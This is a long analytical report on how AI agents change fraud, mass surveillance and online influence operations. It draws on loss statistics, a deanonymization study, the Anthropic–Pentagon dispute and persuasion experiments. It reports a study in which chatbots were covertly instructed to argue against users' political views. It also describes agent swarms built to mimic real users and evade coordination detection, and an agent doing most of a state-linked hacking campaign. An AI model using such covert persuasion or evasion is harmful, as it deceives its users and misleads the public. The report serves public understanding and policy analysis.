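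The $893 million is almost certainly less than the total lost to fraud in which criminals used AI. Victims won't mention AI if they never learn that a chatbot drafted the messages, and the FBI says that many do not realise how far AI may be involved. Every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT, yet victims tied only 7 per cent of investment-fraud losses to AI. Many victims also report nothing, often out of shame, and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, says that reported losses are probably only a fraction of the true total. However, some of the AI complaints may be mistaken, since people often take a human voice for an AI one.

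Even a perfect count of losses tied to AI wouldn't show how much more money criminals stole because of it. If every fraud ring used a chatbot to correct its spelling, all of the losses would be tied to AI, although most of the victims might have lost the money anyway. The trend over time would be more informative, but the 2025 report was the first to include a section on AI (Help Net Security, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, 2026).

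Complaints about investment fraud rose by 52 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the average loss per complaint fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. This could be because criminals used agents to start many more conversations and so reached more people. But syndicates could also have recruited more workers, or victims could have become more willing to report smaller losses.

### What stops the money

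A bank can sometimes save a victim's money even after the victim has been tricked into sending it. When someone reports a fraudulent transfer quickly, an FBI team asks the receiving bank to freeze it. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58 per cent. That is a good result for those cases, but the frozen money equals only about 3 per cent of all reported losses, and it does not always get back to the victim.

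This defence has worked mainly for organisations. In the past, most of the team's cases involved criminals tricking a business into paying the wrong account. People aged 60 and over reported 37 per cent of all losses in 2025, but their cases accounted for less than 6 per cent of the money the team tried to freeze. One likely reason is that a company may notice within days that a supplier has not been paid, whereas a romance-baiting victim can believe for months that their money is growing.

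The FBI therefore also looks for victims who don't yet know they are being defrauded. In 2025, its Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people caught up in cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78 per cent of them didn't know it was a fraud. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each. The estimate depends on a guess about how much more they would have sent, but some cases were clear enough. One victim was about to sell her house to invest $500,000.

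Agents might help expand this work by doing some of the laborious tracing of cryptocurrency payments, which leave a public record. Burns Koven says that tracing one payment to a scam can often reveal hundreds of other victims. In 2025 the operation contacted fewer than a tenth as many people as complained about this kind of fraud, so it has plenty of room to grow.

Banks can also check payments before sending them, but fraud is so rare that even a good filter can flag more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day and 100 of them are fraudulent. A filter that catches 90 per cent of frauds and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest payments would stop 90 frauds and delay about 10,000 honest ones. Burns Koven says banks hesitate to limit what people do with their own money and need clearer guidance on when to step in. More capable AI could reduce false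 alarms, but a customer who trusts the scammer may still insist on paying.

Refund rules affect how hard banks try to stop scams. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of scams that use domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that criminals use. The rule doesn't cover cryptocurrency payments, which romance-baiting scams rely on. Burns Koven recommends that American states require refunds of some payments made at cryptocurrency kiosks, where people can turn cash into digital money. Fraud involving these kiosks cost victims $389 million in 2025, and people aged 60 and over lost two thirds of it.

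Phone companies can block some calls that display a false number. This helps against a stranger who poses as a bank, but not against a scammer who has befriended the victim and whose number the victim has saved.

AI filters have a similar weakness. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them on 250 invented conversations for each kind of scam. Meta's filter flagged 97.6 per cent of the tax scams, which contained threats and urgent demands, and 75.6 per cent of the online-shopping scams. None of the filters correctly identified any romance-baiting conversations. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 per cent of them, but for the wrong reasons, such as flagging an affectionate joke as harassment. Google and OpenAI built their filters to catch abusive language rather than fraud. The test conversations also stopped before anyone asked for money and contained little except friendly messages, so a filter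 that checked one message at a time had almost nothing to detect.

The researchers propose detectors that check a whole relationship for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of investment. A personal agent could do this well because it could read the messages, see the planned payment and look up the trading platform, and it would have no feelings for the supposed friend. But the user would have to let it read private conversations, and a scammer who had already won the user's trust could ask them to switch it off. The agent would probably work best if it could alert a relative the user had chosen in advance, or delay large payments for a day.

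Fraud losses can fall even as AI spreads. INTERPOL reports that losses in Singapore fell in 2025, to about $721 million. That is still a large sum for a small country, and the fall alone doesn't show which of Singapore's defences worked.

### Offenders who work alone

Agents may change who can commit fraud more than they change what large syndicates earn. A syndicate already has hundreds of workers whom it hardly pays, so replacing them with agents saves it little. Someone working alone has no such workforce, and agents could do that work for them. Heiding and colleagues estimate that phone scams with human callers would lose $27 an hour at American wages, while three of the AI voice systems they studied would make a profit of between $1 and $3 an hour.

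They also estimate that building such a system takes about 260 hours of skilled work, worth about $16,000. The most profitable system would earn this back in 226 days with one line calling day and night, or in a little over two days with 100 lines, if each line were equally profitable. That is a big assumption, because a profit of $3 an hour could easily vanish if more people stopped answering unknown calls or banks blocked more payments.

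Offenders can also rent software they can't build themselves. Burns Koven describes a seller called Lighthouse, whose software includes hundreds of templates for fake websites. In 20 days, criminals used it to create about 200,000 sites, which drew in more than a million potential victims. INTERPOL similarly finds that low start-up costs attract people from many economic backgrounds. It has narrower evidence for its claim that agents can run a fraud "from start to finish". It cites only a report by Anthropic, and the steps it lists, such as breaking into systems and setting a ransom, describe extortion by hackers rather than scams in which an offender befriends a pensioner over several months.

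Criminals' use of agents complicates the division between organisations and individuals. Because fraudsters choose how many people to attack, one person with enough agents can gain the advantages that Galanter described for repeat players. A tenant with only one deposit at stake can't become a repeat player by using agents. It makes little difference to a fraud victim whether the agents belong to a syndicate or to someone working alone.

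Organised crime could still profit from these newcomers. A lone offender has to launder stolen money, and specialised networks already sell that service. Some syndicates may come to earn more from supplying other criminals than from running scams themselves.

The police would then have to work differently. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected compounds, and officers can raid a compound and free the people inside. A lone offender with rented agents has no such building, and each one may steal too little to justify an international investigation. Going after the suppliers these offenders share may be more effective, but suppliers are hard to shut down for good. After the United States cut the Huione marketplace off from its financial system, many of its sellers moved to other platforms.

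## Whether intelligence services can now watch everyone

An intelligence service can watch people without any response from them, and most of them never find out. For a long time their main protection was that watching them took too much work. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people and still needed roughly twice as many informants.

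For decades, computers have let intelligence services copy emails and phone calls in bulk, store them, and search them for a name, number or keyword. But a keyword search finds only what someone thought to look for. To learn what a conversation was about, a person had to read or listen to it, and language models can now do much of that work.

### What it cost to follow one person

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what American federal agents would spend to track one car for 28 days. Following it unnoticed would take five cars with an agent in each. With a radio beeper on the car, two agents in a single car could follow it. A GPS tracker would require agents only to fit and remove it.

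| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper and one car | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Records from the cheapest phone company | $0.04 | $30 |

In 2012 the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones*, a case in which police had used a GPS tracker for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani wanted the law to replace the practical protection people had lost. Under their rule of thumb, a new tracking method would violate people's reasonable expectation of privacy if it cost at most a tenth as much as the old one. The GPS tracker would violate that expectation, but the beeper would not.

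These figures don't include the cost of analysing the data. An analyst might go through one car's movements in an afternoon. At that rate, a million cars would keep about 2,000 analysts busy for a year.

### What it costs to read everyone's messages

Someone who writes and receives 10,000 words a day handles 3.65 million words a year, or about 4.7 million tokens. At $0.10 per million tokens, a cheap model would read all of this for about 50 cents. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 243 hours, which would cost about $7,300 at $30 an hour.

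| Reader | Cost per person per year | Cost for 300 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Human at $30 an hour | $7,300 | $2.2 trillion |
| Model at $10 per million tokens | $47 | $14 billion |
| Model at $0.10 per million tokens | $0.47 | $142 million |
| Cheap model, with the expensive one rereading 1 per cent | $0.95 | $285 million |

The United States spent about $106 billion on intelligence in fiscal year 2024. Human readers would cost about 20 times as much, and the country would need more than 36 million of them. The cheap model would cost just over 0.1 per cent of the intelligence budget. The actual cost of reading could be lower still, because most private messages are counted twice, once for the sender and once for the recipient.

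However, the calculation assumes that the service already has the messages, and collecting them costs far more than reading them. Documents leaked in 2013 put the budget of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, at $10.8 billion, or about $34 per American. That is some 70 times the cost of reading, although the agency's main job is to watch foreigners. The National Interest's *The Shrinking Price of Mass Surveillance* cites an estimate that NSA surveillance cost $574 per taxpayer a year, but that looks too high, since it would add up to roughly the whole American intelligence budget of the time.

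The calculation also leaves out the model's mistakes and the staff needed to follow up its findings. How much these matter depends on what the service is looking for. Research on anonymous internet users gives some idea of the problem.

### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could work out who was behind an account. To be able to check the answers, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They had a model remove names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a summary of what was left to an agent with web search.

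The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to guess for nearly all the others. It therefore found 67 per cent of the people, and 90 per cent of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers also tried the agent on 33 scientists who had not revealed who they were. Anthropic had published interviews with them after removing identifying details, and the agent apparently identified nine.

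A second test was closer to what a service would do to find the secret accounts of people on a list. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model first summarised each account, and software picked the 100 summaries most similar to each LinkedIn profile. Another model chose the best of the 100, and a stronger one checked the choice and gave it a confidence score. Accepting only high scores reduced mistakes but also the number of people found. With 99 per cent of matches correct, the researchers found 45 per cent of the people in the main test and 33 per cent in a separate analysis of how the number of accounts affected the results. An older statistical method found 0.1 per cent.

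At 90 per cent precision, recall fell from 68 per cent with 1,000 accounts to 55 per cent with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to 27 per cent with 100 million, which is far beyond their data. People who link their accounts to their real names are also probably easier to find than people who try to hide. People who post more are easier to match. When the researchers tried to match film fans' posts in different Reddit communities, they found 3 per cent of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

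### Why a search of a whole country produces false accusations

The figures so far assume that everyone on the list has an account to find. In a search of a whole country, hardly anyone does. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this case, which in simpler symbols is

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + *pw* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of people on the list who have an account in the pool, and *r* is the recall. The system links a share *w* of these people to the wrong account. It also links a share *f* of the people on the list who have no account in the pool to someone else's account.

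Suppose a government wants to identify the owners of 3,000 dissident accounts, each owned by a different resident, and checks all 300 million residents against them. Suppose also that its system links 45 per cent of the owners to the right account and 0.5 per cent to the wrong one, and wrongly links 0.1 per cent of all other residents to an account. The system would correctly name 1,350 owners, link 15 to the wrong account and accuse about 300,000 people who have no such account. Only about one accusation in 220 would be right. For half of the accusations to be right, the share of non-owners accused would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 225,000.

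Lermen and colleagues are more optimistic about what an attacker could achieve. From a test on Reddit users, they estimate that a cautious system would still find about 9 per cent of its targets at 90 per cent precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had an account to find. That would require a false-match rate, *f*, of about one in a million, but the test included only 5,000 people without a match. Even if the system matched none of them falsely, the true rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000, in which case fewer than 2 per cent of its matches would be correct.

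The same tool is much more dangerous to someone on a short list of suspects, as a journalist's source usually is. If 50 officials had access to a leaked document and one of them writes about it anonymously, the system has a 45 per cent chance of naming the right official. At the error rates above, it has about a 5 per cent chance of accusing one of the other 49, so an accusation would be right about nine times in ten.

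A second source of data could also make the national search workable. If the government checked the 300,000 falsely accused people against phone records, and this wrongly confirmed one in a thousand, only 300 would remain, few enough for investigators to look into by hand. An intelligence service can therefore afford to read everyone's messages, but it needs to combine those messages with other data to pick out the few people it wants.

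### Data that agencies buy

Some of that other data is for sale from data brokers, companies that collect personal information from apps, advertising systems and public records. In a report that the US government declassified in 2023, advisers to the director of national intelligence warned that such data now covers nearly everyone, and that much of it is sensitive information that agencies could once have got only by targeting a particular person, if at all.

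American intelligence agencies buy commercial data about people without a warrant. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data, and that it had allowed staff to search the data from the United States five times in two and a half years. In January 2024 Wyden published a letter in which the NSA confirmed that it bought some records of Americans' internet connections. These records show which computers contacted each other, but not what people wrote. The NSA said it did not buy location data from phones known to be in the United States.

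Five searches in two and a half years is very few, probably in large part because each one needed approval. Agents could search such data all day, so a rule about who must approve each search matters more than it did when staff ran every search. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

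### What AI companies have disclosed

Governments seldom describe their own surveillance, so some of the evidence on how they use AI comes from the companies that supply it. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media. The users claimed the tool sent Chinese security services live reports on protests in the West. That October, OpenAI reported that another user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would track the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by comparing transport bookings with police records.

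A proposal doesn't prove that anyone built the system, and a sales pitch may be exaggerated. The makers of the protest-monitoring tool used ChatGPT for help with code and sales material, but the tool itself seems to have run on an open-weight model from Meta. A ban by OpenAI would not stop such a tool.

Agents have also done some of the hacking that intelligence services use to collect data. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers broke into only a few of the organisations. All of these reports come from American companies and concern a rival of the United States, so they are a poor guide to which governments use AI most.

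### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A public dispute over American agencies' own plans began in early 2026. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking. They banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow every lawful use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

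According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that it had until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused, and President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

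The government mainly argues that Congress and the courts already set the limits, and that a company that adds its own gains a veto over an elected government. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was illegal. Officials also doubted that they could rely on Anthropic during an operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the company had wanted the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Anthropic told the department before the ban that it had no objection to that use.

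Anthropic argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Data purchases are an example. If an agency may buy records of millions of people's movements, a contract that permits any lawful use lets it have a model study every one of those people. Parnell's assurance doesn't rule this out, because officials could consider it lawful and not call it mass surveillance. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

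Anthropic's terms would have been a weak safeguard even if the department had accepted them. The company cannot see what the department asks Claude or enforce the limits by technical means, so the ban depended on the department keeping its word. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised these concerns.

The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them. It found that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, but that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The ruling lets the Pentagon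 keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinions. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk even if its motives are good, because Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that is open about its restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement could face the same threat.

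On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that the company argued the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Neither ruling decides how far the government may use AI to watch Americans. Meanwhile, other suppliers have seen that a refusal can lead to penalties.

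### Warrants and encryption

A warrant can restore some of the protection that high costs used to provide. Investigators have to justify each target to a judge, which limits how many people they can watch, however cheap surveillance becomes. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant before obtaining a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* argues that the reasoning in *Carpenter* and *Jones* also covers police centres that use AI to analyse camera footage. Agents could weaken this safeguard by writing warrant applications, because a judge who received ten times as many would have less time for each.

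The American rules leave many people out. Agencies maintain that *Carpenter* doesn't apply to data they buy, and US services can generally watch foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that Britain's former bulk interception system lacked adequate safeguards, including for journalists' confidential material. But it accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk if independent bodies supervise the process from start to finish.

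Encryption protects people without a judge having to intervene. If a message is encrypted end to end, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it, so an intelligence service that intercepts it can't use a model to read it. The service may still learn who contacted whom and when. It can also break into a phone, but this costs far more than 50 cents, so it once again has to choose its targets.

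Governments sometimes press companies to weaken this protection. Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from Britain in February 2025, after the government reportedly demanded access to users' data. Personal agents could create another weakness, because they have to read their users' messages in decrypted form. If an agent does this on its maker's servers, a government can demand the messages from the maker. An agent that runs on the user's device, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, avoids this.

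### Watching the state

Journalists can use the same kinds of data to investigate the state. In 2020 the research group Bellingcat and its partners used phone and travel records bought on Russia's black market to name security officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny before his poisoning. In 2024 German journalists received a free sample of 3.6 billion phone locations from a data broker. They could use it to find the homes of people who apparently worked at military and intelligence sites.

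Agents should make investigations like these much cheaper, and a newsroom doesn't have to match an intelligence service's budget or watch everyone to expose a single abuse. But it usually has only records that are for sale or have been leaked, while a service can also intercept messages and order companies to hand over data.

Individuals can also use the tools to protect themselves. Someone who writes anonymously could pay a few dollars for an agent to try to identify them, and then avoid the details that gave them away. But the agent can check only the data it can reach. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which four places and times could single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of phone records. A writer who removed every personal detail from their posts could still be found through records they didn't know existed.

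This secrecy also makes surveillance hard to challenge in court. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court turned away lawyers, journalists and human-rights groups who challenged a surveillance law, because they could not show that the government was intercepting their messages or was certain to do so. A better AI agent would help a tenant argue over a deposit, because the tenant has seen the lease, but it can't answer evidence that the other side keeps secret.

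Individuals can't match an intelligence service by getting better agents, so they have to rely on judges, inspectors and legislators who are allowed to see its records. Agents could help these overseers a great deal. An inspector who used to check a small sample of a service's searches could have a model read all of them, just as the service can now use models to read everyone's messages. This would work only if the service kept complete logs and the inspector could act on the findings, and a government that spies on its opponents to stay in power has good reason to prevent both.

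## Whether agent swarms can drown out or steer individuals

Some governments, companies and campaign groups want to change what people think, or to make it look as if most people already agree with them. Faking that agreement used to take a lot of staff, because someone had to write the posts of every invented supporter.

### From fake accounts to swarms

In 2016 a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency used fake Twitter accounts to try to influence Americans. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of what it posted, and researchers later found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) argues that agents could remove the limits that human staff put on such operations.

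Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated a script, often at the same time, which made them fairly easy to spot. In a swarm, each account has a lasting identity and keeps a record of what it has said. The agents share a goal but express it in different words, and they adapt to replies on their own, checking in with a central system only occasionally. They can also test versions of a message on real users and copy whichever gets the best response.

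Suppose 40 people in a town's online forum discuss a planned bypass, with 28 against it and 12 in favour. A construction company then adds 30 agents that support it, so a resident who reads the thread sees what look like 42 people in favour and 28 against. A moderator would have deleted 30 new accounts that all posted the same sentence, but these accounts joined months ago, have since asked about dentists and complained about the bins, and each give a different reason for wanting the bypass.

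People often treat other people's opinions as evidence, which is reasonable if the others made up their minds independently. If 100 residents guess what a bypass will cost, and each is typically wrong by 20 per cent in a random direction, their average will typically be wrong by only 2 per cent. But if an agent swarm has first convinced them all of a figure that is 15 per cent too low, the average will be about 15 per cent too low, however many residents guess.

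Much of this is a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues document some steps towards it, such as deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers' software will collect them as training data. But they describe their claims about the main harms, including false consensus and mass harassment, as conditional. The 2025 preprint by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues hedged less and called swarms "imminent". A follow-up from October 2026 with two of the same authors, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. It predicts that teams of people using AI will come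 first.

Message testing is also limited because, according to the preprint, a swarm can't improve without feedback it can measure. It can count likes within minutes, but it can't see whether people changed their minds or how they voted. A swarm that learns from likes may therefore get better at entertaining people who already agree with it.

### How much one conversation can do

In experiments, talking to a chatbot about politics has had large effects on people's views. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to each person added little, which suggests that swarms may gain little from it. The methods that made models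 more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a later series of experiments that compared AI with skilled people, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a non-political chat, AI moved their ratings by about 13 points, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and ordinary people by 4.7.

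The debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Forty-three of them returned after coaching that let them study the AI's methods, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Before that, its replies had averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words.

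In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity. These results make it harder to believe that trained people will generally match AI at persuading people in writing. They don't directly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, since supporting a policy or giving to charity doesn't necessarily go against a person's interests.

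The draw between the debaters and the slowed-down AI matters for social media because posts there are usually short. The AI's advantage came from putting a lot of information in front of someone who kept reading, and a 50-word post leaves little room for that. People scrolling a feed are also not paid to finish the conversation, and they see rival messages, jokes and photographs between posts. A swarm could post thousands of times as often as a person, but that would not be equivalent to having one long discussion with a reader.

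### What happens outside a paid study

The best test of this difference is a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a working chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbots could raise the subject only when it fit the conversation, such as one about jobs. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

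| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The 1-point shift could be due to chance, although the shift on the broader attitude scale probably isn't. The effect was weak partly because four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. But people whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up weren't persuaded any more than the others, so a passing mention also seems to be much less persuasive than a real discussion.

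Both steps have to work for persuasion to spread. If one voter in 50 had the open conversation, its 21-point effect would average only 0.4 points across the electorate. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures suggesting that such conversations are rare. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, and people asked whom to vote for in about 0.01 per cent.

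This experiment tested a company steering its own users rather than a swarm, but it suggests that a platform agent would have difficulty secretly changing its users' politics. People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. The result is less reassuring about shopping, because a chatbot rarely gets a natural chance to mention basic income, while a shopping agent can favour a sponsor's product every time its user buys something.

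### Operations that reached few people

AI companies' reports on misuse of their models also suggest that producing messages is easier than getting people to read them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single batch of AI-written posts in which some got tens of thousands of views and others got almost none. The difference was probably due mainly to how popular the posting accounts already were.

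OpenAI also found a campaign of Chinese origin that tried to stir up opposition to American data centres, but saw no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. OpenAI has an interest in finding that misuse of ChatGPT does little harm, but it is also building data centres and could have gained from blaming the opposition on China, which makes its finding of limited spread easier to believe.

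People still did much of the work in these operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented personas of Chinese immigrants in the United States to encourage an influencer who criticised the country. They also asked ChatGPT for code to log in to accounts automatically and manage replies on several platforms, and had it edit their work reports. Another user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Companies can only report the operations they notice, so a swarm that ran on open-weight models and was never caught would be missing from this evidence.

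### The sceptics' case and the reply

Sceptics argue that propagandists have always had enough convincing text. The internet already held far more political argument than anyone could read, so another million posts would mostly compete with each other for the same few minutes of a voter's day. Even campaign advertisements, which professionals write and campaigns pay to show to voters, have small effects.

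Earlier warnings about AI also give reason for caution. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected a flood of deepfakes to mislead voters. Meta later reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election-related and other misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the major campaigns. Meta had an interest in that conclusion, and fact-checkers can't rate a fake they don't recognise, but nobody has shown that AI decided a major election that year.

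One reply is that small effects can still matter. A chatbot company that moved 1 per cent of two million voters in the same direction would shift 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. Another reply, still untested, is that swarms could build the popular accounts that OpenAI found so important, because an agent can spend a year gaining followers before it mentions politics.

A swarm can also reach people through others who pass its message on. The October follow-up cites an estimate that only 36 per cent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, and radio is still the most common source of news in the African countries surveyed. But those who are online include many journalists, officials and teachers. If a radio host mistakes a swarm's posts for public opinion and repeats them on air, listeners cannot see the accounts they came from.

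The sceptics' argument is weakest where someone has to read the messages. A voter can ignore a feed, but a journalist who receives 5,000 abusive messages in a day can't easily ignore them all, because one might contain a real threat or a tip from a source. Checking them at five seconds each would take about seven hours. Schroeder and colleagues warn that swarms could drive critics out of public life with attacks like this that look like spontaneous anger. They do not document a case, but such an attack would not need to persuade anyone. Public officials who ask for comments are in a similar position, and in their case the evidence goes beyond forecasts.

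### Twenty thousand letters about gas heaters

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air-quality agency voted on rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric ones. The agency expected the cleaner air to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Proposals on its agenda usually draw fewer than ten comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing it, and the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

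The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired it. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the region's gas utility. That doesn't show that Sempra paid for the campaign, and Klink did not answer when the Los Angeles Times asked who had. The newspaper traced the emails through public records requests, according to its report, which Government Technology syndicated as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Klink had already taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored article.

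It is uncertain whether AI wrote any of the letters. In Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, CiviClick's chief executive says the company did not use AI for this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. CiviClick also says it contacted more than half a million people, in which case about 4 per cent would have had to agree to send a letter.

Some of the letters were false, whether a person or an AI wrote them. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Five replied, of whom two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of letters sent without the person's knowledge could be from about 15 to 95 per cent.

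The effect on the vote is also unclear. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But a federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue over the rules, almost 40 local governments opposed them, and about 250 people attended the meeting, many of them worried about costs. Two changed votes would have reversed the result, so either the emails or the threat of a lawsuit could have decided it. The Sierra Club, which had supported the rules, reported in *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) that 22 state and local officials asked for a formal investigation in March 2026.

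A similar dispute in New Mexico involves comments on both sides. The state's attorney general examined all 17,419 comments on an air-quality permit for Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, reports that about 60 per cent were copies of one letter in favour. About 4,700, mostly against, came from only 17 internet addresses. If the two groups don't overlap, fewer than 3,000 comments fall outside them. Several public officials also said they had not written comments submitted in their names.

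The attorney general said that a number of the comments could not count as a measure of public opinion until the state had verified them. He did not say who was responsible or whether anyone had used AI. The permit was still pending at the end of October, when Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) described a dispute over the timetable.

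Neither case needed a swarm. Campaign firms could already send thousands of messages with form letters and mailing lists, but officials could see that the letters were alike. Agents could make every letter different, with a plausible story about a broken boiler or a child with asthma. This harms individuals even if nobody uses their names, because an official who stops trusting comments may ignore the sincere ones.

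### Detecting coordination

The first defence that Schroeder and colleagues propose is software that constantly looks for accounts acting together. It would examine how accounts behave rather than judge which opinions are true. But real people coordinate too. If a tenants' union asks 10,000 members to send the same letter, those members will look far more suspicious than 10,000 agents that each write a different one. Attackers could also train agents to imitate the bursts of activity in real protests.

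Platforms have the data for this work but not always the motive, because fake accounts add to the activity figures that attract advertisers. The *Science* article therefore recommends outside audits and financial penalties for platforms that do too little. It also warns that a government could misuse these powers to punish platforms it dislikes, and that politicians who benefit from manipulation may not want to stop it.

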